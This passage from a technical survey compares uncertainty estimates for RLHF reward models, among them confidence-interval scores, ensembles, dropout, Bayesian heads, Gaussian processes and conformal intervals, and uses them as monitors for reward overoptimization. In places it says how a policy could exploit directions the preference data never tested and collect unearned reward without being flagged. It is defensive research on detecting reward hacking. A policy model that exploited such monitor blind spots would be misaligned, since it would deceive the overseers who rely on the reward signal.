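Write $z_i = e_{i,c}-e_{i,r}$ for the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. The Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is $-\log\sigma(\phi^\top z_i)$. Its second derivative with respect to the head, summed over the data, is the Hessian

$$\sum_i w_i\,z_iz_i^\top,\qquad w_i=\sigma(\phi^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(\phi^\top z_i)\big).$$

The Hessian measures how quickly the fit worsens as the head moves away from its best value. If a vector $v$ is perpendicular to every $z_i$, moving the head by any multiple of $v$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data contain no information about the head along $v$. Without the weights $w_i$, and with a regulariser, the Hessian becomes the difference matrix

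$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top .$$

The proof by Zhang and colleagues also reduces to these differences. It starts from a sum in which each response's embedding is multiplied by the predicted probability that annotators choose that response minus the true probability. Within a pair, the predicted probabilities add up to one, and so do the true ones. The two coefficients are therefore equal and opposite, and the embeddings enter the sum only through their difference $z_i$. The individual embeddings reappear only in the unsupported switch to the norm of $M$.

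Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already published a confidence region based on differences. For a reward that is exactly linear in fixed features, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top .$$

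Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $B$ limits the length of the head, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible rewards, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper as related work but do not use its matrix. *RewardUQ* gives the weighted Hessian for its Bayesian linear head.

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that preferences come from a reward. They keep every preference model whose predicted probabilities on the recorded pairs are close to those of the best-fitting model, measured by the sum of squared differences. For a linear Bradley–Terry head near its estimate, the change in pair $i$'s predicted probability is approximately $w_i z_i^\top(\phi-\hat\phi)$, so this condition also limits the head only along the directions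 $z_i$.

To see what $M$ adds, let $m_i$ be the midpoint of the two embeddings in a pair. Then $e_{i,c}e_{i,c}^\top+e_{i,r}e_{i,r}^\top = 2m_im_i^\top+\tfrac12 z_iz_i^\top$, and so

$$M=\tfrac12 H+\tfrac12\lambda I+2\sum_i m_im_i^\top .$$

The midpoints depend on the prompts and responses in the data but do not affect any predicted choice. Including them makes the matrix larger and the scores smaller. A given vector's score under $M$ is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times its score under $H$, and it can be smaller than its score under $H$ by any factor.

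### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the preference data consist of 100 pairs. In each one, the chosen response has the embedding $(2,1)$ and the rejected response has $(1,1)$. With $\lambda=1$,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}501&300\\300&201\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The comparisons show that annotators like a larger first coordinate. They contain nothing about the second, which was 1 in every response.

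We compare two new responses with a reference response at $(2,1)$, taking $b=1$. The response at $(4,1)$ differs from the reference only along the first coordinate. Its score is $\sqrt{2^2/101}=0.20$ under $H$ and 0.27 under $M$. The response at $(2,5)$ differs only along the second coordinate, and its score is 4.0 under $H$ and 0.87 under $M$. The response at $(2,5)$ is therefore more uncertain under both matrices, but its score is 20 times the other's under $H$ and only about 3 times under $M$.

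The sum of squared training scores, which is roughly the number of directions the data cover, shows the same problem. Under $M$, the 200 training responses give 1.93, as if the data covered both directions. Under $H$, the 100 training differences give 0.99, which is correct because they cover only one. On a real reward model, the same sum under $H$ is roughly the number of dimensions, out of 4,096, that the comparisons tested.

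Centring the embeddings fixes this case. If we subtract the average embedding $(1.5,1)$ from every response's embedding before building $M$, the second coordinate becomes zero throughout the training data and $M$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(51,1)$. The response at $(2,5)$ then scores 4.0, as it does under $H$.

But centring fails if the second coordinate varies between prompts but never within a pair, as it would if it recorded the prompt's topic. If it is 1 for both responses in half of the pairs and 5 for both in the other half, the differences are the same as before, so $H$ doesn't change. The centred $M$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(51,801)$.

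| Second coordinate in the pairs | Matrix | Score of $(2,5)$ | Score of $(4,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | $M$ | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| always 1 | $M$, centred | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| always 1 | $H$ | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 or 5, equal within each pair | $M$ | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1 or 5, equal within each pair | $M$, centred | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 or 5, equal within each pair | $H$ | 4.0 | 0.20 |

In the second data set, both versions of $M$ rank the responses in the wrong order because they assign less uncertainty to the direction that no comparison tested than to the one that every comparison tested. A policy that learned to vary its responses along the untested direction could collect an arbitrary reward for it without being flagged. Subtracting each pair's own midpoint would fix this, but it would also turn $M$ into $H$, apart from a factor of two and a change in $\lambda$.

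$M$ can still serve as a crude detector of unfamiliar text, even though it is the wrong matrix for uncertainty about the head. Suppose a prompt comes from a topic far outside the preference data, so that the second coordinate is 50 for every response to it. Under $H$, a response at $(4,50)$ scores 0.20 relative to a reference at $(2,50)$, the same as if the topic were familiar. This is correct if the true reward is linear in the embedding, because the topic's contribution cancels. But if people judge answers on that topic by other standards, the low score is misleading. Scored alone under the $M$ of the first data set, the same response gets a much higher score of 10.3.

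The derivation supports $H$, but Zhang and colleagues tested $M$. The saved embeddings are enough to compute both scores, so it makes sense to compare them on the reward model in question.

### Scoring a response alone or against a reference

With $H$, the choice of reference strongly affects the score. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information only about the second coordinate, so the score of $(1,1)$ alone grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, while the score of the difference between the two never exceeds 1. The same happens with the 100 pairs above. The training response $(2,1)$, scored alone under $H$, gets 1.02, almost all of it from a coordinate that has the same value in every training response. At $\lambda=0.01$, its score rises to 10.

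*RewardUQ* scores single responses with a matrix of differences between paired responses. To bound the difference in reward between two responses, it takes the upper bound for one minus the lower bound for the other, which adds their widths. The pair $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ occurs 100 times in the data. Its two widths add up to 2.02 times the multiplier, whereas the width of the difference itself is 0.10 times the multiplier. The interval is twenty times too wide because it includes uncertainty that the two responses share, which would cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other.

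Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed reference vector from all features and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. This works when the untested coordinates are the same everywhere, but if they vary with the prompt, the score still includes the prompt's contribution. In the second data set above, a response at $(4,5)$ scores 4.0 against the fixed vector $(2,1)$ but 0.20 against a response at $(2,5)$ to the same prompt. It is better to use a separate reference for each prompt, which also removes the offset $f(x)$ that comparisons can't determine.

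Zhang and colleagues use reference responses in their training method, though not to define the score. They accept any reasonable answer, such as a good human-written response or one from the starting policy. Responses from the starting policy are useful for monitoring because the score then begins near zero and measures uncertainty about how much the reward has changed since training began. An odd reference response raises the scores of all other responses to its prompt, so it helps to average the embeddings of several reference responses. Each averaged embedding takes 16 kB, and we need to compute it only once.

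We can also score a whole batch in two ways. The first averages the individual scores. The second, which appears in the training objective of Zhang and colleagues, averages the embedding differences into a single vector $g$ and then computes $\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. By the triangle inequality, the second score is never larger than the first, and it can be much smaller. For example, two responses at $(2,5)$ and $(2,-3)$ with a reference at $(2,1)$ each score 4.0 under $H$, but their differences from the reference cancel, so the second method gives the batch a score of 0. The second method suits questions about the policy's average reward, but a monitor meant to catch individual overrated responses needs the average of the individual scores, or their upper tail.

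### The regulariser

Zhang and colleagues describe $\lambda$ only as a regulariser for inverting the matrix, and they don't report its value. This omission may matter little with $M$. In the first data set, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 moves the score of $(2,5)$ from 0.87 to 0.89. Under $H$, the same change moves it from 4.0 to 40, while the score of $(4,1)$ stays at 0.20. In a direction that no comparison tested, the score is the distance divided by $\sqrt\lambda$.

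Under $H$, $\lambda$ affects the ranking as well as the scale. When $\lambda$ is tiny, any response that differs from the reference in an untested direction outranks every response that doesn't. When it is huge, the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, so the score is roughly proportional to the distance from the reference. In the Bayesian version, $\lambda$ is the inverse of the prior variance of each head weight, so $\lambda=0.01$ means a standard deviation of 10 per unit of distance in an untested direction.

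Theory offers little help in choosing a value. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues allows $\lambda=0$ if the differences span the whole space. Otherwise they suggest a value which, converted from their average to a sum, is

$$\lambda=\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{B^2\gamma^2}.$$

For $d=4{,}096$, $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and rewards between $-3$ and $3$, this regulariser is about 2 million. Embeddings can then have length up to 3, so the squared difference between two embeddings is at most 36, and 76,500 comparisons contribute at most about 670 per dimension on average. The regulariser is about 3,000 times as large, so it would outweigh the data.

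*RewardUQ* searched over $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and each was best for at least one base model. Its formulas also show how easy it is to get the scale of $\lambda$ wrong. The paper fits the head by minimising the *average* loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi\|^2$, but adds the same $\lambda$ to a matrix that *sums* over the data. Multiplying the first expression by the number of comparisons, $n$, shows that the matching regulariser is $n\lambda$, which is 620 for 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda=0.01$. Using 0.01 instead makes the score in an untested direction about 250 times as large as the fitted penalty implies.

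Values of $\lambda$ don't carry over between reward models, because doubling the length of all embeddings requires four times the $\lambda$ to get the same scores. A fraction of the unregularised sum's average eigenvalue (its trace divided by $d$) transfers better. Each candidate requires one factorisation, so we can try a dozen and keep the one whose ranking best matches known errors.

### Weighting the pairs

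The weights $w_i$ in the Hessian make evenly matched pairs count most. *RewardUQ* leaves them out, following earlier work on active learning, where annotators label new pairs in rounds and the head changes after each round. Every change in the head changes all the weights, so a weighted sum would have to be recomputed over all the pairs. This reason doesn't apply to a monitor, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Weighting then takes one extra multiplication per difference vector.

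Weighting can change the score a lot. If the head in the first data set is $(3,0)$, the rewards in every pair differ by 3 and each weight is 0.045. The first entry of the weighted matrix is then 5.5 instead of 101, and the score of $(4,1)$ rises from 0.20 to 0.85. However, errors in the head's predictions carry over to the weights. A reward model that has memorised its training choices predicts large differences everywhere, so nearly all of its pairs get small weights, including pairs whose true rewards are close. If the model is much less accurate on validation pairs than on training pairs, the unweighted matrix is the safer choice.

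### Tuning b

For ranking responses or tracking the score over time, we can set $b=1$. The multiplier matters when training subtracts the score from the reward or optimises against the lowest reward in the confidence region. In *RewardUQ*, it is 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head and 2 for two of the other methods. The 0.5 isn't comparable with the values between 1 and 3.9 that Zhang and colleagues tried, because the scores come from different matrices.

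Zhang and colleagues explain that they couldn't fix the confidence level $\delta$ in advance, because a small $\delta$ can make training too cautious to improve the policy, while a large one can send it in the wrong direction. So they trained a policy with each candidate value of $b$ and chose the value for which the average uncertainty per batch stabilised late in training and the policy reached the highest reward on validation prompts. They measured that reward every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint of each run.

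The second criterion is less reliable outside a synthetic experiment. Without a gold model, the validation reward is the proxy reward, which overoptimization inflates. On its own, this criterion would favour a small $b$, because a weaker penalty lets the proxy reward climb higher. Only the first criterion favours a larger $b$, and it relies on the score that the tuning is supposed to calibrate. If the score misses some kind of error, the policy can exploit that error and still satisfy both criteria. A few hundred new human comparisons between the candidate policies would provide a test that doesn't depend on the reward model.

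Rescaling the rewards also changes the effect of $b$, because the score is in the reward model's raw units. Some PPO implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation. If the code does this before it subtracts the score, the size of the penalty relative to the reward drifts during training. Zhang and colleagues removed this step after they found that the running standard deviation kept growing and shrank the rewards. They then multiplied the penalised reward by a running factor to restore the original scale, since subtracting a penalty otherwise acts much like lowering the learning rate.

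## Choosing between this score and other uncertainty estimates

The confidence-interval score treats only the weights of the reward head as uncertain. Other methods treat more of the network as uncertain, and some train the network to predict how much people's judgments will vary. The choice affects how much computation the estimate takes and which kinds of error it could reveal.

### Training several reward models

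To build a full ensemble, developers train $K$ reward models with different random seeds, sometimes on different resamples of the comparisons. For each response, they average the $K$ rewards and use the standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate. Because the members share labels, they tend to give similar rewards to responses like those in the training data. On unfamiliar responses, the rewards depend more on each member's random starting point, so disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. If all the members have learned the same mistake, however, they will agree and the estimate will miss it.

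A standard deviation estimated from a few ensemble members is imprecise. If the rewards are roughly normal, its relative error with $K$ members is about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is 35 per cent for five members and 16 per cent for twenty. A small ensemble will therefore often misrank two responses whose uncertainties are close.

Offsets between members can also inflate the standard deviation. Suppose one member gives rewards of 5 and 3 to two responses to the same prompt, and another gives them 1 and $-1$. Both members agree that the first response is better by 2, but the standard deviation for each response is 2.8. *RewardUQ* reduces this effect with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. We can also subtract each member's reward for a reference response before computing the standard deviation, which gives the correct value of zero in this example.

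Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves most of an ensemble's memory by storing the pretrained network once, plus one small adapter per member. Training freezes the pretrained weights and changes only the adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA adapters change the computation inside the network, so an ensemble of eight still needs eight forward passes for every response. This is Zhang and colleagues' main objection to using LoRA ensembles in policy training. Low-rank changes also limit how much the members can differ, and one earlier method adds a penalty to keep them diverse.

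### Varying only the last layer

Several methods use less compute by running the language model once and modeling uncertainty only in the head that maps its embedding to a reward. One of these, in *RewardUQ*, trains an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen embedding, each with two layers of 128 units. Unlike a linear head, they can represent a reward that depends on interactions between the embedding's coordinates. A further penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights, so that the heads still differ where the data don't constrain them.

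This kind of spread shrinks faster than the confidence-interval score as data accumulate. In the simplest case, linear heads fit numerical rewards by least squares. Let $s_j$ be the amount of data along one axis and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards the starting weights. Each head keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+s_j)$ of its starting weight along that axis. If the starting weights have variance $1/\lambda$, the spread between heads is $\sqrt\lambda/(\lambda+s_j)$, whereas the confidence-interval score with $b=1$ is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+s_j}$. With $\lambda=1$ and $s_j=9{,}999$, the spread is 1/100 of the score. The heads all fit the same noisy labels, so their spread leaves out the error that this noise causes. Training each head on a different resample of the comparisons makes the spread include some of that error.

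Monte Carlo dropout gets its variation from one network. During training, it sets random coordinates of a layer to zero. To score a response, we repeat this with several random masks and take the standard deviation of the resulting rewards. With dropout rate $p$ just before a linear head, and the surviving coordinates scaled up to preserve the average, the variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \phi_j^2\,e_j^2 .$$

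This formula has no term for the training data. In the earlier example, the embeddings in each of the 100 pairs differ only in the first coordinate. With a head of $(3,0)$, $p=0.1$ and the reference at $(2,1)$, the response at $(4,1)$ gets an uncertainty of 2.0. The response at $(2,5)$ gets zero because the head gives no weight to the second coordinate, even though the training pairs never differ in it. The score based on the difference matrix $H$ ranks the two responses in the opposite order, at 0.20 and 4.0. Last-layer dropout is therefore a poor choice for detecting directions that the training pairs don't cover. Dropout in lower layers doesn't reduce to this formula.

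The dropout method in *RewardUQ* uses a policy trained by direct preference optimization instead of a separate reward model. The reward is a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method applies dropout masks just before the layer that predicts the next token, so the formula above doesn't hold exactly for it either.

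A *Bayesian linear head* puts a normal prior on its weights, with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The posterior given the comparisons has no simple form because the likelihood contains the sigmoid. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable head, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance. If the Hessian's weights on the comparisons are dropped, the reward for a fixed embedding $e$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{e^\top H^{-1}e}$, which is the confidence-interval score built from $H$ with $b=1$.

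The multiplier $b = 173$ calculated earlier makes the interval hold for every response at once, even in the worst direction. A posterior instead gives a probability for one response at a time, so a multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval in any number of dimensions, provided we trust the prior, the linear form and the normal approximation.

The intervals in *RewardUQ* are much narrower than that. It omits weights that are never above 1/4, so in directions where the data outweigh the regulariser, its standard deviation is at most half the posterior standard deviation computed with those weights. It then multiplies its standard deviation by 0.5, so the interval in those directions extends at most a quarter of a posterior standard deviation either way and contains at most 20 per cent of the posterior probability.

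A *Gaussian process* drops the assumption that the reward is linear in the embedding. It instead assumes that similar embeddings have similar rewards, with a kernel function $k(e,e')$ that says how strongly two rewards should correlate. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all the recorded comparisons, $c$ those between a new response and the comparisons, and $N$ the noise variances. The remaining variance in the new response's reward is

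$$k(e,e)-c^\top(K+N)^{-1}c .$$

The second term is the part of the prior variance that the data remove. With the linear kernel $k(e,e')=e^\top e'/\lambda$ and a noise variance of 1 for every comparison, the expression equals $e^\top H^{-1}e$, so the confidence-interval score built from $H$ is a special case of a Gaussian process.

A common alternative uses the kernel $k(e,e')=\exp(-\|e-e'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, in which correlation fades with distance at a rate set by $\ell$. Suppose we have precisely measured the reward of an embedding of length 1, and a new response has an embedding of length 3 in the same direction. A linear model gives the new response low uncertainty. With this kernel and $\ell=1$, the correlation between the two rewards is only 0.14, so 98 per cent of the new response's prior variance remains. The kernel's estimate is much better if the true reward levels off or reverses, as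 it might for ever longer answers. But in thousands of dimensions, almost every new embedding may lie far from all the others, and then the kernel gives high uncertainty everywhere unless we choose $\ell$ well.

### Predicting the spread of judgments

A mean-and-variance model outputs an average reward and a variance for each response. *RewardUQ* explains that the reward in this model varies from one judgment to the next, instead of being fixed as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so the variance measures aleatoric uncertainty.

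Comparisons alone can barely determine this variance. If the difference between two rewards has mean $\Delta$ and variance $v$, the probability that annotators prefer the first response is approximately $\sigma\big(\Delta/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$. This probability is 73 per cent both for a mean difference of 1 with no variance and for a mean difference of 2 with a variance of 7.6. Lou, Yan and colleagues likewise conclude in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) that a model can't learn the uncertainty of human preferences from the Bradley–Terry loss. They instead train on ratings of response attributes, and measure epistemic uncertainty separately by how much an ensemble of such models disagrees.

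The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, including 3.5 trillion multiplications per forward pass. All figures are calculated, and those for computation and memory cover only what each method adds to a single reward model.

| Method | Extra multiplications per response | Extra memory | What it treats as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-interval score | 17 million | 67 MB | weights of a linear head |
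| Bayesian linear head | 17 million | 67 MB | weights of a linear head |
| 20 small heads | 11 million | 43 MB | weights of a nonlinear head |
| Exact Gaussian process | 3.6 billion | 26 GB | any smooth function of the embedding |
| Dropout, 20 masks, with a reference policy | 4.8 trillion | 14 GB | which coordinates the last layer receives |
| LoRA ensemble of 8 | 25 trillion | 0.3 GB | the whole network, within low-rank changes |
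| Full ensemble of 5 | 14 trillion | 56 GB | the whole network |
| Mean and variance | 4,096 | under 1 MB | spread in people's judgments |

### The comparison in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods: 20 small heads, 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, dropout with 20 masks, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from the general-purpose Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

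They chose hyperparameters on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons with AI-generated labels. To check that the results held on other data, they also trained on a Skywork data set of 77,000 comparisons and on the 273,000 comparisons used for the Tulu 3 model. All final scores come from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

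The main metrics depend on whether the intervals of two responses overlap. A prediction is *confident* if they don't, and *true* if the preferred response has the higher reward. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs that are both confident and true. The confident-false rate (CF) is the share that are confident but wrong. If $w$ is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, the paper's ranking score is

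$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w)+\alpha w}.$$

With $\alpha=0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong, regardless of its accuracy. With $\alpha=1$, the score is CT minus CF. The researchers chose $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise.

Even at that setting, the score depends heavily on accuracy, so a higher score doesn't prove that a method flags errors better. For example, a reward model might rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly, with a CT of 50 per cent and a CF of 5 per cent. It is then confident in five-eighths of its correct predictions and only a quarter of its wrong ones, which gives a ranking score of 0.46. Another model ranks 90 per cent correctly and gives every response a zero-width interval. Its ranking score is higher, at 0.62, even though its intervals contain no information.

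*RewardUQ* measures calibration separately. It groups predicted preference probabilities into bins and averages the distance between the prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. For bounds, only observed frequencies outside the predicted limits add to the error. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would therefore have no calibration error, so this metric is informative only alongside the confident-true rate. In the hyperparameter search, the researchers required a calibration error below 0.05 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds, then ranked the remaining settings by $\mathrm{RS}_{0.2}$.

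The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small-head ensembles did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the small-head ensembles both keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when they started from a Skywork model. With plain Qwen 3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the embedding to the task.

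The gains from larger models levelled off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in those models. The paper's appendix reports that the confident-false rate fell more slowly with size than the confident-true rate rose. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds. The exception was the small-head ensemble, whose bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, possibly because of overfitting.

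These results are encouraging for the confidence-interval score, because anyone who adds it to a finished reward model already has an embedding tuned for rewards. However, they support only the version built from $H$, since the Bayesian head doesn't use $M$. The saved embeddings can also be used to train an ensemble of small heads as a second check. Training 20 heads for one pass over 153,000 embeddings takes about 5 trillion multiplications, less than two forward passes of the reward model. If the heads' predictions diverge for a response that has a low score under $H$, the reward may depend nonlinearly on the embedding. A LoRA or full ensemble is worth the extra compute mainly when we suspect that the embedding has lost a relevant distinction, because no last-layer method can detect that.

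*RewardUQ* doesn't show whether any of these estimates rises during overoptimization, because the researchers left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of policy training. RewardBench's responses are fixed, and none came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model under test. The metrics also count wrong rankings rather than measure the reward gap. The 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which included ensembles and a Gaussian process, does compare uncertainty with known true rewards.

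### Intervals when annotators differ in reliability

All the estimates built on the Bradley–Terry model assume that annotators are equally consistent. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace this with a reliability factor $\rho(a)$ that depends on characteristics of the annotator $a$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\rho(a)\,[r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)]\big).$$

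When two responses differ in reward by 1, an annotator with a factor of 1 picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and an annotator with a factor of 2 picks it 88 per cent of the time. An annotator with a factor of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative factor tends to pick the worse response.

The method estimates the reward head and the reliability factors in alternating steps. It then approximates the head's error with a normal distribution, much as the Laplace method does, but each pair's weight in the information matrix also includes $\rho(a)^2$. It subtracts a term from this matrix to account for uncertainty in the reliability factors, which widens the intervals.

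These intervals cover a single reward function, which all annotators must share and which must be exactly linear in a fixed embedding. They don't cover an individual annotator's preferences or errors in the embedding. If some people prefer short answers and others long ones, no reliability factor can represent both groups as sensible judges, and at best the model treats one group as preferring worse answers.

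Liu and colleagues checked coverage in simulations where all these assumptions held and the reward had only three features. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94 per cent of the time with 200 comparisons, and about 95 per cent with 600. The theory also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows.

The application to real data differs greatly from those conditions. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and turned their ratings into 42,306 comparisons. They trained on four-fifths of these, with an embedding of 2,048 dimensions. Estimated reliability was higher for people somewhat familiar with language models and lower for those unsure whether they had used one. No one knows the true rewards in PRISM, so the experiment can't test how often the reward intervals contain them.

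The paper also compares two responses incorrectly. It adds the variances of their rewards because it treats responses from two different language models as independent. But both rewards come from the same estimated head, so they share uncertainty that should cancel in the comparison. *RewardUQ* has the same problem when it adds two widths. In the earlier data set of 100 identical pairs, adding variances gives an uncertainty of 1.43 instead of 0.10.

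Two examples in the paper suggest the same problem. One compares film reviews whose rewards differ by 0.02, and the other compares cocktail recipes whose rewards differ by 1.55. Although the texts are very different, both intervals extend 1.16 on either side of the estimate. A large component common to all the embeddings could make the widths nearly constant, and a constant width is useless for ranking.

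Liu and colleagues also tested whether their intervals help to choose between answers. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, chose the one with either the highest reward or the highest lower bound, and scored the choice with a separate 7-billion-parameter gold model. Across four selection rules and five numbers of candidates, the lower bound gave a better result in 17 of 20 comparisons. But using the lower bound did little to reduce overoptimization. When the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the average gold score fell by about 50 points with either method, from 294.7 to 244.3 using the reward and from 299.8 to 249.7 using the lower bound. The decline with the lower bound should have been smaller if the intervals had been much wider for overrated answers.

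### Conformal intervals and a changing policy

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoid assumptions about a linear head by measuring the size of errors on held-out data. Their method, UARM, needs numerical ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating. The 0.9 quantile is the value that 90 per cent of ratings for such a response should fall below. To learn it, training penalizes a prediction below the observed rating nine times as heavily as one equally far above it, which pushes the prediction towards the 0.9 quantile. The predicted median serves as the proxy reward.

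Conformal calibration then sets how many neighbouring quantile intervals to join. For each response in a held-out calibration set, UARM finds the smallest number $m$ such that the narrowest block of $m$ neighbouring intervals contains the actual rating. With 999 calibration responses and a target coverage of 90 per cent, it takes the 900th smallest of these numbers, $\hat m$. The prediction interval for any new response is its narrowest block of $\hat m$ intervals.

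The coverage guarantee assumes that the new response is *exchangeable* with the calibration responses, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 responses is equally likely. Its $m$ is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks 900th or lower is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the quantile model is poor, but only on average over responses. Pan and colleagues also prove coverage for nearly every individual response by further assuming that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that each response's ratings have a single peak.

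The width of UARM's interval mostly reflects how much ratings vary for a given kind of response. Conformal calibration adjusts the width for the model's typical error, but the predicted quantiles don't necessarily spread out on unfamiliar text. UARM is therefore more like a mean-and-variance model than an ensemble or the confidence-interval score.

UARM uses the width to change GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an *advantage* for each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Responses with positive advantages become more likely. UARM converts each interval width into a noise variance $n_i$ and subtracts the average noise from the group's reward variance to get a signal variance $s^2$. The new advantage is

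$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is still the plain group mean. The conversion divides the full width by the normal quantile, 1.645 for a 90 per cent interval. A normal interval is twice that many standard deviations wide, so the formula makes the noise variance four times too large.

Keeping the plain mean also lets an unreliable reward affect the other answers' advantages. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8 and a long-winded one gets 20, which raises the mean of the four rewards to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of $-0.15$ and the long one $1.66$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the others, the long answer's advantage falls to 0.40, but the good answer's also falls, to $-0.22$, because the unreliable reward still raises the mean.

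Pan and colleagues compare UARM with other methods on three data sets of rated responses. For each method, they take the half of the test responses that it scores as least uncertain and compute on that half $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
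| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also has the smallest squared and absolute errors on all three. But the methods differ in their predictions as well as their selections, so part of its lead may come from better predictions. Selecting half the responses can also reduce errors just by picking ones with similar ratings. On HelpSteer, dropout cut the mean squared error from 0.611 to 0.437 while $R^2$ barely changed, which implies that the variance of the ratings was about 27 per cent lower in its selected half than in a random half.

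Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no experiment in which they trained a policy. Their test and calibration responses come from the same data sets, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption in their tests. They acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable.

Even mild selection can break the coverage guarantee. Suppose 16 responses have the same true reward, and the errors in their proxy rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. An interval of $\pm1.645$ around each proxy reward has a 90 per cent chance of covering the true reward. If we keep only the response with the highest proxy reward, its interval covers the true reward 44 per cent of the time, because we have selected for a large positive error. Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection at every step,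 and also produces responses unlike any in the calibration set.

A known correction weights each calibration response by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For a policy, we could calculate these weights exactly if the calibration responses came from the starting model. But the weighting shrinks the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of at least $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. At a divergence of 10, this factor is about 22,000, so 10,000 calibration responses would have an effective size below one. Restoring the guarantee would require collecting new ratings of the policy's responses as it changes. Pan and colleagues leave this online calibration to future work.

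## The experiment that tested the score against known true rewards

Zhang and colleagues computed the confidence-interval score during training runs where they also knew the reward gap. On both of their data sets, the score rose almost in proportion to the gap and tracked it at least as closely as an ensemble of three reward models of the same size did. This is the most direct evidence that the score can signal overoptimization. But it comes from 2023 LLaMA models, which are small by 2026 standards, and from training conditions chosen to make overoptimization as severe as possible.

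### Setup

The experiment used two public collections of human comparisons. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 dialogues, each with two responses from an AI assistant. TL;DR, from OpenAI, contains Reddit posts with two summaries each. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each collection in half, and used one half to train reward models and the other to train the policy.

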